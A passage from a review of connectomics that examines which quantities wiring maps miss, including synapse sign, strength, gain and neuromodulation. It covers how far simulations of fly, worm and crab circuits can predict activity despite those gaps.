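Schuhknecht's thesis describes how such an experiment works. The experimenter records from two neighbouring neurons in a slice of living brain, makes one fire every five or ten seconds, and measures the other's response at least 100 times. The experimenter also fills both cells with dye, finds every place where the first cell's axon seems to touch the second cell's dendrites, and examines each under an electron microscope. In one pair, only two of three apparent contacts turned out to be synapses. Two people independently outline the dense patch of protein at each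 synapse, without knowing how strong the connection was. The response shrinks as it travels to the cell body, so Schuhknecht corrected for each synapse's distance along the dendrite.

When two synapses joined the same pair of neurons, the recording gave only their combined effect. Schuhknecht divided this effect between them by assuming that each contributed in proportion to its size. Comparisons between pairs are therefore better evidence for the link between synapse size and strength than comparisons within a pair.

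The result in mouse cortex also may not generalize, because it concerns one class of excitatory cell in one region, and the cells fired rarely in Schuhknecht's procedure. Cortical synapses with the largest responses tend to weaken most when signals arrive in quick succession, so their size may overstate their strength when the brain is more active.

Synapse count is a cruder guide to connection strength than synapse size. The 2021 experiment estimated that each synapse had at least 2.7 release sites on average, so a synapse isn't a fixed unit of strength. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes earlier recordings from pairs of neurons in rat cortex, in which strength varied 20-fold and correlated only weakly with the number of synapses. In simulations from that earlier work, release probability accounted for most of the variation. *Multiquantal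 release underlies the distribution of synaptic efficacies in the neocortex* (2009) studied the same kind of connection but concluded that strength follows the number of release sites, not their release probability. It also found that these sites can outnumber the synapses by more than ten to one. Under either explanation, the count would be a poor guide to the strength of an individual pair's connection.

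*Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* reports that synapse counts in the fly approximate total contact area, but that neither the count nor a partner's share of a neuron's inputs is guaranteed to predict strength. Two connections with equal counts could have synapses of very different sizes. Inferring strength from area also requires assuming that the relationship between them in mouse cortex holds in an insect.

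Researchers can reasonably use a synapse count to separate major connections from minor ones, and models built on counts have predicted animal behavior with some accuracy. Knowing the types of the two connected cells should improve estimates of connection strength. de Kock and Feldmeyer (2023), in *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*, reviewed recordings from several species and found a median strength of 0.5 millivolts, with most of the variation associated with the types of cell connected. If a map identifies cell types, researchers could assign each connection the average strength for its combination of types, but they would still miss differences between individual pairs of the same types.

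### Thresholds and gain

Even if a map gave the exact sign and strength of every synapse, it wouldn't show how a neuron turns its inputs into output. Neurons differ in firing threshold (the input needed to make them fire) and gain (how steeply their output rises with input). Both depend partly on ion channels, whose properties Jain and Lichtman include among the values that a simulation needs but structure alone can't supply.

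A cell's shape helps predict how voltages spread through it. Schuhknecht built a computer model of one neuron from its traced dendrites, but had to set three electrical constants by fitting the model to voltages recorded from living cells. Most neurons in a connectome have no such recordings. Jain and Lichtman propose that AI could estimate the missing values by finding the ones that best reproduce recorded activity, given the wiring. This would require recordings from the same tissue, and different combinations of values might fit those recordings equally well.

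### Adding molecules to the map

Recording molecules along with the wiring would fill some of these gaps. Jain and Lichtman describe methods that image the same tissue with both light and electron microscopes and match the pictures. LICONN, a method from Tavakoli and colleagues, needs no electron microscope. It embeds the tissue in a gel that swells to about 16 times its original width, so that a conventional light microscope can resolve the finest fibres. Antibodies, which bind to chosen proteins, then mark those proteins in color.

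Labelling synaptic proteins makes it much easier to tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses in mouse cortex. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled one protein found at excitatory synapses and another found at inhibitory ones, and no synapse carried both. On eleven stretches of dendrite, about 90% of the synapses were excitatory and 10% inhibitory. They also labelled a type of glutamate receptor, so the method can record some of the receptor information that electron microscopy misses.

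LICONN can also show gap junctions, but the published test did not map the ones between neurons. It labelled connexin-43, a protein that forms gap junctions between astrocytes, which are support cells. Mapping electrical synapses between neurons would require antibodies against the gap-junction proteins that neurons use.

Labelling each additional protein takes more imaging time and another color, and some proteins no longer bind their antibodies after the tissue has been processed. To save colors, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network to predict the positions of two synaptic proteins from the structure alone. In a test region, the network found synapses about as accurately as labelling did.

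Imaging large volumes is also slow. The largest volume analyzed in the study was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and took 6.5 hours to image. At that speed, one microscope would need about nine months to image a cubic millimetre, the size of the largest electron-microscopy datasets, and a mouse brain is hundreds of times larger. The method also uses preserved tissue, so it can't directly measure release probability, threshold or gain. Knowing which receptors a synapse has narrows down its sign, but doesn't give the voltage change the synapse produces.

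### Which quantities are known?

An AI network has counterparts for only some of the quantities that connectomes lack. A unit's outgoing weights can have different signs, so Dale's principle doesn't apply. A unit's bias roughly corresponds to a firing threshold. Gain depends on the activation function and the size of the weights, and anyone with the network can calculate it. Release probability, receptors and electrical synapses have no direct equivalent. The last column of the table assumes full access to the network.

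| Quantity | Electron-microscopy connectome | AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | In the connectome, with tracing and detection errors | Known exactly |
| Weak connections | Partly in the connectome, but count thresholds often remove them | Known exactly |
| Number of synapses per pair | In the connectome, with detection errors | Not applicable |
| Transmitter | Mostly recoverable from images | Not applicable |
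| Sign | Mostly recoverable, but uncertain where it depends on the receptor | Known exactly |
| Strength | Partly recoverable from synapse size and cell type | Known exactly |
| Release probability | Missing | Not applicable |
| Receptors | Missing, though molecular labels can add some | Not applicable |
| Electrical synapses | Many missing | Not applicable |
| Firing threshold | Missing | Known exactly, as the bias |
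| Gain | Missing | Known exactly |
| Neuropeptide signals | Mostly missing | Not applicable |
| Activity | Missing unless recorded separately | Known exactly for any input |

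## How much do missing signs, strengths and cell properties limit prediction?

An electron-microscopy connectome lacks several of the numbers that determine how a neuron responds. Researchers have tested how much this matters by simulating neural circuits from their wiring and filling in the missing numbers in different ways. Some simulations of the fly's brain predicted more than one would expect without those numbers, though mostly on coarse questions such as whether a neuron responds at all.

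### The rate model

Much of the theory treats a neuron's activity as a single number, its firing rate. In a standard version of this rate model, the activity of neuron $i$ at the next moment is

$$r_i(t+1) = f\left(g_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j(t) + b_i + u_i(t)\right)$$

Here $r_j(t)$ is the current activity of neuron $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the effect of the connection from $j$ to $i$. Neuron $i$ has gain $g_i$, and its bias $b_i$ acts as its firing threshold. $u_i(t)$ is input from outside the network, such as light falling on the eye. This is the formula for an AI unit with activation function $f$, with time and a separate gain added.

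The weight of a connection has three parts:

$$w_{ij} = s_{ij}\, n_{ij}\, q_{ij}$$

The connectome gives the number of synapses $n_{ij}$, with some errors, and transmitter predictions give most of the signs $s_{ij}$. Neither gives the strength of a single synapse $q_{ij}$ or each neuron's gain and bias. For the female fly's brain, this leaves one unknown strength for each of 2.7 million connections and an unknown gain and bias for each of 139,255 neurons, or about three million unknown numbers in total.

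Some of these unknowns can be combined. If all the synapses onto a neuron were twice as strong and its gain were half as large, its activity would be the same, so a model needs only the product of gain and strength. But small errors in that product can change the prediction a great deal. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each step multiplies their activity by 0.9. After 20 steps, 12% remains. With the same wiring diagram but a multiplier of 1.1, the activity grows almost sevenfold.

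*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge* describes a similar effect in a model of part of the fly's navigation system. The researchers randomly varied the model's synapse strengths, with a standard deviation of 20%, and sorted the resulting activity into 15 types. In three types the neurons were almost silent, and in five they fired as if in a seizure. Only two types had all the key properties that experimenters had observed in flies. The types don't represent equal shares of the simulations, so these counts don't give the probability of getting one of those two.

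### Different settings with the same activity

Circuits with different synapse strengths and cell properties can also produce similar activity. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, varied these strengths and properties in more than 20 million simulated versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric network, which produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Some very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

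A wide range of parameter settings can produce the same rhythm, even when researchers specify that rhythm closely. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits that shared the same order of cells starting and stopping firing, with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

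Many different guesses at the missing properties can therefore reproduce the rhythm. But models with the same normal activity may give different answers about what would happen if a cell were silenced. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that perturbations, such as injecting current, can reveal differences between circuits that otherwise seem identical.

It is less clear whether real animals vary as much as the models. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question Prinz and colleagues' conclusion. Goaillard and colleagues (2009) measured several properties of cells and synapses in each crab and compared them with the output of that crab's circuit. They recommend collecting as much data as possible from each animal. Otherwise, a model built from averages could combine values that never occur together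 in one crab.

Cell properties may also matter more than synapse strengths in this circuit. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models that had different parameters but similar output. It found that changes to intrinsic conductances, those of the cell's own ion channels, disrupted the rhythm more than changes to synaptic ones. If the same is true elsewhere, a connectome with perfect synapse strengths would still lack the more important parameters. But pyloric cells fire in repeated bursts, which depend heavily on ion channels, so the result may not apply to the many sensory circuits that mostly pass signals along.

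### One free number for a whole brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues replaced nearly all the unknowns in the fly's brain with shared values. They gave all 127,400 simulated neurons the same resting voltage, firing threshold and other electrical properties, taken from earlier work. Each incoming spike raises or lowers a neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two neurons, and the voltage then leaks back toward rest. If it reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, which they kept the same throughout the brain.

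The model produces individual spikes instead of a firing rate, but it needs the same information about signs, strengths and cell properties. According to its equations, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active together to make a resting neuron fire.

Most of the tests concerned feeding. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only one of 100 simulations with the weights randomly shuffled.

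Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9. Predictions about silencing were less accurate. Flies need five of the ten types for a normal response to sugar, but only three of those five met the researchers' criterion in the model, which was that silencing the type reduced MN9's firing by more than 20%.

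The largest test was a screen of 106 cell types, which the researchers activated with light in living flies. The model correctly predicted ten of the 14 types that made the flies extend the proboscis, and wrongly predicted one other. This result is more informative than the model's 95% accuracy, because most types had no effect and predicting no movement every time would have been 87% accurate. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% without the screen.

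Some of the model's correct predictions were not obvious from the wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, a neuron involved in grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings confirmed it. In the simulation, the second group also excited three inhibitory neurons that suppressed aBN1, and silencing those three restored aBN1's response. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in flies. The model also predicted correctly that a little-understood class of taste neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very concentrated.

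The failures have different causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it doesn't activate MN9 in the model. Phantom probably inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which allows the feeding circuit to fire. Neurons in the model are silent until excited, so there is no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to remove. In the rate model, this would be an error in the bias, and measuring neurons' resting activity might fix it.

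A second cell type, Usnea, has a strong effect on feeding in experiments but almost none in the model. Disrupting a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the cell. This suggests that Usnea acts partly through an unmapped pathway. If so, more accurate synapse strengths alone would not fix the prediction.

Shiu and colleagues also didn't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate. The 91% figure therefore mostly measures how well the model predicts whether a neuron responds or affects behavior, and is little evidence of how well it predicts how much or when.

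### Letting a task choose the missing numbers

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used a task to set the unknown parameters. They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1,513,231 connections, in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a response speed, and all connections between the same two types shared a strength per synapse. The researchers took the signs of the connections from gene-activity data on transmitters and receptors. This left 734 parameters to set, about 600 of them synapse strengths.

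Lappalainen and colleagues trained these numbers so that the network could estimate motion in videos. A second network translated the simulated neurons' activity into motion estimates, but it received only one moment of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings of neurons, so all such recordings were available for testing.

They trained 50 versions, concentrated on the ten that performed best, and compared them with 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark. The median prediction across the versions was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark ones. But they predicted that a brief flash of light would excite a cell type called Tm4, when the flash actually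 inhibits it.

The study also removed information from the model to find out which measurements mattered:

- Models with the full connectome but random values for the 734 unknowns still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but not for directions of motion.
- Preferences for light or dark remained predictable without synapse counts, provided that the signs were available.
- Models without synapse counts could predict whether a neuron preferred some direction of motion, but not which direction.
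- When all excitatory types shared one set of properties and all inhibitory types another, the predictions were about as poor as with random values.

How much a missing measurement matters therefore depends on what is being predicted. Signs were enough to predict a coarse property such as a preference for light, but predicting the preferred direction of motion also required synapse counts and training.

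Even with all this information, training didn't always produce the same result. In some of the 50 versions of the model, the T4c neurons preferred upward motion, as they do in real flies. In others they preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the versions with the direction backwards did only 0.4% worse than those with it right. A single recording of a T4c neuron would be enough to identify the correct group, and would also rule out models with the wrong responses in two of the cell types that feed into it.

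Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks to measure how much unknown connection strengths reduce prediction accuracy. They built networks that recognized handwritten digits, treated them as brains, and tried to predict their activity from simulated connectomes. When the connectomes showed only which connections existed, the median correlation between predicted and true responses was 0.85 for networks with 10% of possible connections, but only 0.38 for networks with 80%. When the connectomes also included noisy estimates of strength, the median correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

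Unknown connection strengths do less damage when wiring is sparse, because there are fewer of them to estimate and fewer possible solutions. This helps in the fly brain, where only about 0.01% of pairs of neurons are connected. But the digit networks had no unmapped pathways and their models used the correct equations for the units, advantages that no model of a brain has.

### Does the task need the real wiring?

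A network's success at a task is weak evidence that its wiring matters. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained the same fly model to report the direction of a moving edge, using either the real connections or random ones. When both networks started from the same random parameters, their errors were almost the same. When both started from parameters already trained on the real wiring, the error after five training steps was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring.

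Dhiman also used a stricter null model that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. Against it, the real wiring had no advantage in error or average activity. However, the rewiring made only 250,000 swaps among about 1.5 million connections, and each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds were unchanged. The comparison with fully random wiring is better evidence, although it too covers only the first ten steps of training.

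This doesn't contradict Lappalainen and colleagues, who tested whether individual model neurons behaved like real ones. A randomly wired network could learn the task equally well without any neuron matching its real counterpart. Dhiman's result suggests a stricter shuffling test than the one in Shiu and colleagues' study. Their shuffling preserved the overall distribution of weights but not each neuron's total input, and MN9 may have stopped firing partly because those totals changed. A shuffle that preserved them would show how much the exact connections matter.

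### Recording a few neurons

Researchers can fill in the missing numbers from recordings instead of by training on a task. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many neurons they would need to record. They used simulated "teacher" networks in place of brains. A "student" network had the teacher's connections but not its gains, biases or other cell properties. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons in the two networks.

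The student network predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance after training on a small number of recorded ones, but failed to do so without the connectome. Two of the teacher networks used real fly wiring, one from a movement circuit in the larva and the other from the system that tracks heading in the adult.

The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. If 10,000 neurons follow mixtures of the same five patterns, recording a few neurons may be enough to identify those patterns. A network of 500 neurons with 50 independent patterns would need recordings from more neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can also rank neurons by how much recording each one would improve the predictions.

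This is encouraging for connectomics, but the student was given the exact connections and the teacher was also a model. Someone modelling a real brain would also have to deal with wrong signs, uncertain strengths and chemical signals outside the synapses.

Models of mammalian brains are starting to combine all these kinds of data. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex from wiring, measured synapse strengths, the electrical properties of cell types and recordings of activity. They trained it on brief responses to moving stripes, and it also reproduced responses to new contrasts and natural scenes. Because the model combines so many kinds of data, it is hard to tell how much the wiring contributed.

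### Measuring effects directly

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how neurons affect one another, using the connectome as a first guess at those effects. Recordings alone can't rule out that a shared input drives both neurons, so the experiment would stimulate chosen neurons with random pulses of light. Nothing in the brain influences the timing of the pulses, so if another neuron's activity follows them, the stimulated neurons must have caused it.

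The fly's brain has more than ten billion possible pairs of neurons, far too many to estimate without a guide. Pospisil and colleagues therefore begin with a guess $\mu$ for each effect, proportional to the synapse count and with the predicted sign. For one stimulated neuron and one target, their estimate reduces to a weighted average:

$$\hat{w} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{w}_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,\mu$$

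The weight $\lambda$ on the connectome is close to 1 when data are few or noisy, and falls toward 0 as the experiment continues. For pairs of neurons without a synapse, the connectome-based guess is zero. A wrong guess slows the method, but enough data will correct it.

In Pospisil and colleagues' simulation of 121,327 neurons, using the connectome reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. But they had generated the simulated brain's true effects by randomly varying the connectome, so the connectome was bound to help. They haven't tried the method in a living fly, which would require recording voltages and stimulating neurons independently in the same animal. Researchers have yet to combine the necessary techniques.

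Their analysis also shows that knowing every synapse's strength wouldn't give a fixed value for each neuron's effect on another. That effect depends on the voltages of both cells, so it changes with the state of the brain. It would be proportional to the synapse count only under narrow conditions.

### Predicting activity and finding modules

Nobody has measured what share of the failure to predict brain activity comes from missing measurements. The clearest figures come from the digit networks. In the dense ones, unknown strengths caused most of the failure. In the fly, synapse counts and predicted signs were enough to answer most of the yes-or-no questions researchers asked about feeding and grooming. Missing measurements probably account for a larger share of the errors in timing and firing rates, which depend more on the properties of individual cells. Other failures have different causes,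 as with Usnea, where the signal seems to travel outside the mapped synapses.

A model can predict neural activity without helping much to find functional modules. The successful simulations calculate each neuron's activity from its inputs, and none of them divides the wiring into modules, so a researcher still has to work out which neurons perform a task together.

Shiu and colleagues' model shows why the second job can remain difficult. At matched levels of stimulation, sugar activated 377 neurons in the model and water activated 391, and 250 neurons responded to both. Only two responded to both sugar and bitter tastes. A partition could separate sweet from bitter quite well, but it would have to split up the sugar and water circuits or merge them. Measuring every gain and synapse strength might change the numbers, but there is no reason to expect the overlap to disappear.

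Pospisil and colleagues grouped neurons differently, using a version of the rate model with no biases, equal gains and no function $f$. They looked for patterns of activity that keep their form as they grow, fade or oscillate. Each of the ten strongest patterns depended mainly on about 50 neurons, and the strongest matched a circuit that other researchers had proposed for comparing motion across the two eyes. These groups are based on how activity would spread rather than on how densely the neurons connect, so they may be better candidates for functional modules, but they depend on the assumption that the missing numbers don't vary much between neurons. Pospisil and colleagues note that ordinary clustering has also recovered known fly circuits, but that it is unclear what dynamics would make those clusters perform separate computations.

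## How do signals outside the mapped synapses change what wiring does?

Even a connectome that included every sign, strength and gain would describe a nervous system in only one chemical state. In extrasynaptic signalling, neurons release substances into the surrounding fluid, where they can reach cells that have no synapse with the sender. Some of these substances excite or inhibit their targets much as a synapse would. Others act as neuromodulators, which change how neurons and synapses respond to further signals, often for seconds or longer and in many cells at once.

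### From release to effect

A neuron makes neuropeptides by cutting up longer proteins, and stores them in packets called dense-core vesicles. A vesicle releases its peptides by fusing with the cell's outer membrane, often away from synapses. In the worm, this fusion depends on a protein called UNC-31. The peptides diffuse through the fluid between cells, and a cell responds only if it has a matching receptor. Most of these receptors activate another protein inside the cell, and the reactions that follow can open or close ion channels or change how much transmitter a synapse releases. Monoamines, small transmitters that include dopamine and serotonin, often act in a similar way.

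In the rate model, such changes alter a neuron's gain, its bias or the strength of its connections. If $m$ stands for the concentrations of all the modulators around a circuit, the model becomes

$$r_i(t+1) = f\left(g_i(m) \sum_j w_{ij}(m)\, r_j(t) + b_i(m) + u_i(t)\right)$$

The synapse counts stay the same for every value of $m$, but the behavior of the circuit may not.

Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a molecule travelling 25 micrometres, a thousand times the width of a synaptic gap, needs about a million times as long as one crossing the gap. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, give time scales of milliseconds for chemical synapses and seconds or longer for monoamines. Even so, dopamine and serotonin released in the worm's head can affect motor neurons in its tail.

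It is harder to establish how far peptides travel. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, inferred this from where worms make peptides and their receptors. Of 23 receptors that each respond to a single peptide, they found 21 in at least one neuron that touches no neuron producing that peptide. For example, only the ASG neurons produce CAPA-1, and their axons run in one of the four layers of the worm's main nerve bundle, but cells in all four layers have the CAPA-1 receptor. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that neurons don't make receptors that no peptide can reach, and it doesn't show how fast peptides travel or at what concentration they arrive.

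The effect of a modulator also depends on the receptor and on the pattern of release. Some of the worm's motor neurons have both an excitatory and an inhibitory receptor for dopamine. Brief release of the peptide FLP-20 from touch-sensing neurons makes the worm temporarily more responsive, while chronic release from the same neurons contributes to long-term changes in its smell circuits.

### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

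The clearest case of modulators changing what a circuit does comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. It contains the pyloric network and produces the fast pyloric rhythm, which filters food, and the slower gastric mill rhythm, which chews it. Neuroscientists have determined the connections between these neurons from anatomy and cell recordings, according to *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide*. This kind of "functional wiring diagram" turned out to be incomplete without the modulators, although researchers in the mid-twentieth century had hoped it would explain how small nervous systems control behavior.

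Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, began her career by questioning the common view that a circuit's connections determine its output. According to *Women in Neuroscience*, she set out to identify the chemicals that stomatogastric neurons use to communicate and discovered that modulators directly changed the circuit's activity.

A single modulator can act at many points in the circuit at once. *Dopamine*, a review of that chemical's role in movement, reports that in the pyloric network it changes several currents through the neurons' own ion channels, the strength of their synapses, how that strength changes with use, and where on the axon spikes begin. Modulators can also shift individual neurons toward one rhythm or the other, so the set of neurons that produces a given rhythm isn't fixed.

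Synapse counts can't reveal such a shift. As a simplified example, suppose a neuron receives 20 synapses from a cell in the fast rhythm and 20 from a cell in the slow one. In one chemical state, each synapse from the fast cell has a strength of 0.9 and each synapse from the slow cell has a strength of 0.1. The totals are 18 and 2, so the neuron mostly follows the fast rhythm. A modulator that reverses these strengths makes it mostly follow the slow rhythm. The counts are 20 and 20 in both states, so they give a clustering program no basis for assigning the neuron to either group.

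Some of these influences come from hormones in the blood rather than from a neighbouring neuron. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* studied a gastric mill rhythm in an isolated crab nervous system, driven by a neuron that releases a peptide into the ganglion. The researchers built a Vaseline wall around the ganglion so that they could bathe it separately in saline or crab blood. How hormones tune the circuit's modulation depends on whether the crab has fed, and a map of connections does not include hormones in the blood.

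The wiring still limits which rhythms are possible. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes modulation and plasticity as selecting from a menu of latent circuits, and cites the crab ganglion as an example of modulation. On this view, a connectome contains the circuits that could be selected, and it is a mistake to treat one partition of it as the list of circuits in use.

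### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

The crab ganglion shows what modulators can do in a very small circuit. The best evidence from a larger nervous system comes from the experiments behind the worm's signalling graph. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used a laser to stimulate neurons in 113 worms from a genetically altered strain. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron, usually chosen at random, for up to half a second, and they continued for up to 40 minutes in each worm.

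The published version, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, about 6%, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. A separate test identified pairs with reliably no response, and many pairs passed neither test. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to show a response than other pairs, but a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed none.

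A missing response doesn't by itself contradict the wiring diagram, because signals also travel through intermediate neurons and can cancel out. The experiment measures effective connectivity, the influence one neuron has on another in a given state, by any route. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network to predict each pair's response from the wiring. They took connection strengths from synapse counts and most of the signs from gene activity, and used common assumptions for everything else.

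Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. To score the overall agreement, the researchers fitted a straight line through zero and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is a measured response, $\hat{y}$ the response the line predicts and $\bar{y}$ the average of all the measured responses. Perfect agreement would give 1. The result was below 0, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have worked better than the wiring. This sounds worse than it is. The wiring predicted almost no response for many pairs, and a line through zero can't make up for that with a constant, so $R^2$ can be negative even when the predictions contain some information.

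Wrong signs and strengths explained only part of the disagreement. When the researchers fitted them to the measured responses, using only connections in the connectome, the agreement improved but remained poor. The fitting treated the network as linear and at rest, so better values may exist. Creamer's model did much better with mapped connections alone, so some of the mismatch probably came from the simulation rather than from missing pathways.

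### Worms that release fewer peptides

Randi and colleagues tested for missing pathways directly by repeating the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31. These worms release far less from dense-core vesicles, so they lose most signalling by peptides and monoamines, but their ordinary synapses should still work. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded in the mutants. Their signals also matched the wiring better than normal worms' signals did, as expected if extrasynaptic signals cause part of the discrepancy. The match was still poor, so there must be other causes too.

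The best example is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms all three responded strongly, and in the mutants their responses were weaker or absent. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to them take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

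The researchers then searched for other pairs that responded reliably in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in mutants. They found 53, or about 4% of the 1,310. This is a minimum, because the search would miss pairs that communicate through synapses and peptides in parallel, and because with only 18 mutant worms, many pairs had too little data to establish that a response was absent. A pair could also qualify if its signal travelled through synapses for part of the route and peptides for the rest.

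In these 53 pairs, the signals arrived about as quickly as in the rest, some in less than a second. Peptides can therefore act quickly as well as slowly adjust a circuit, at least in an animal as small as the worm. In a larger brain, diffusion may make such signals too slow or too weak.

Peptides can also reverse the apparent sign of a mapped connection. The heat-sensing neuron AFD has a synapse onto AIY that, judging by their genes, should inhibit AIY through glutamate. But AFD excites AIY, which the researchers attribute to peptides. A wiring graph with signs inferred from genes would include this connection but mark it as inhibitory.

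The mutant experiment doesn't perfectly isolate extrasynaptic signals. UNC-31 also regulates transmission from nerve to muscle, and *Loss of neuropeptidergic regulation of cholinergic transmission induces homeostatic compensation* reports that muscle cells adjust when that regulation is missing. If neurons adjust in a similar way, the mutants' synapses may differ from normal ones. The researchers also recorded from worms that were held still and came from an unusually slow strain, which crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

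The experiment was also not designed to detect changes in gain. A modulator that made a neuron easier to excite without activating it would show up only as variation between trials. Many neurons did respond to some stimulations of the same partner and not to others, and sometimes the sign of the response changed. Randi and colleagues didn't identify the cause of this variation, which could be modulation, plasticity or differences between worms.

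### The worm's chemical networks

Researchers have also used gene expression to map these pathways. If one neuron produces a chemical and another has a receptor for it, the first may be able to signal to the second. Bentley and colleagues connected every such pair to build a network for monoamines and a partial network for peptides, the latter based on 12 receptors. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues later used 92 pairings of peptide and receptor genes to build two networks. The short-range network connects matching neurons only if they have fibres in the same bundle, while the mid-range network connects matching neurons anywhere in the same part of the body.

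| Network | Connections | Share of all possible connections | Share with no matching synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | About 2,300 | 2.5% | Not applicable |
| Monoamines (Bentley and colleagues) | 1,940 | 2% | 96% |
| Peptides, partial (Bentley and colleagues) | 7,035 | 8% | 97% |
| Peptides, short-range (Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues) | About 31,000 | 34% | 95% |
| Peptides, mid-range (Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues) | About 40,000 | 44% | 96% |

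For monoamines, the last column counts gap junctions as synapses. Only 18 neurons release monoamines, but most of the worm's neurons have receptors for them. For example, two neurons release tyramine and 114 have receptors for it, but only seven of those 114 receive a synapse from a tyramine-releasing neuron. Many neurons that do receive synapses from monoamine-releasing neurons have no known receptor for the monoamine. Bentley and colleagues suggest several explanations, including a second transmitter, undetected receptors and synapses that don't work.

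Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues found 1,522 pairs of neurons with both a synapse and a possible peptide connection. These pairs make up about two-thirds of the wired connections, but the overlap in the table looks low because they are only 5% of the much larger short-range peptide network. Peptides could therefore alter most of the wired connections and also add many new routes.

These connections are only possible ones. We can't tell from the genes whether a neuron releases enough peptide to matter, or whether the receptor excites or inhibits. The maps are also incomplete. The worm has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, and the 2023 map includes peptides for only 51 of them. Matching genes are weak evidence that any one pair of neurons signals this way. Most of the 53 pairs from the mutant experiment had a suitable peptide and receptor, but in networks this dense, so would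 a third or more of randomly chosen pairs. The evidence for RID is stronger because the researchers could also rule out a good wired route.

The peptide network doesn't divide neatly into modules. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues found no distinct groups with standard methods unless they discarded many of the weaker edges. More than half of the worm's neurons, 156 in all, belong to a core with 68% of all possible connections. By the formula for dense graphs used earlier for cortex, the best division of such a core into two equal groups would have a modularity of only about 0.23. The researchers found three clusters of neurons with similar inputs, which they called the motor, sensory and hub cores, but neurons can have similar inputs without being densely connected to each other.

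Even the pharynx, the worm's clearest wiring module, is less separate in the chemical network. Every type of pharyngeal neuron gets at least 90% of its possible peptide inputs from outside the pharynx, which may help explain the pharynx's strong links to other groups in the signalling graph.

### Can researchers add the missing layers?

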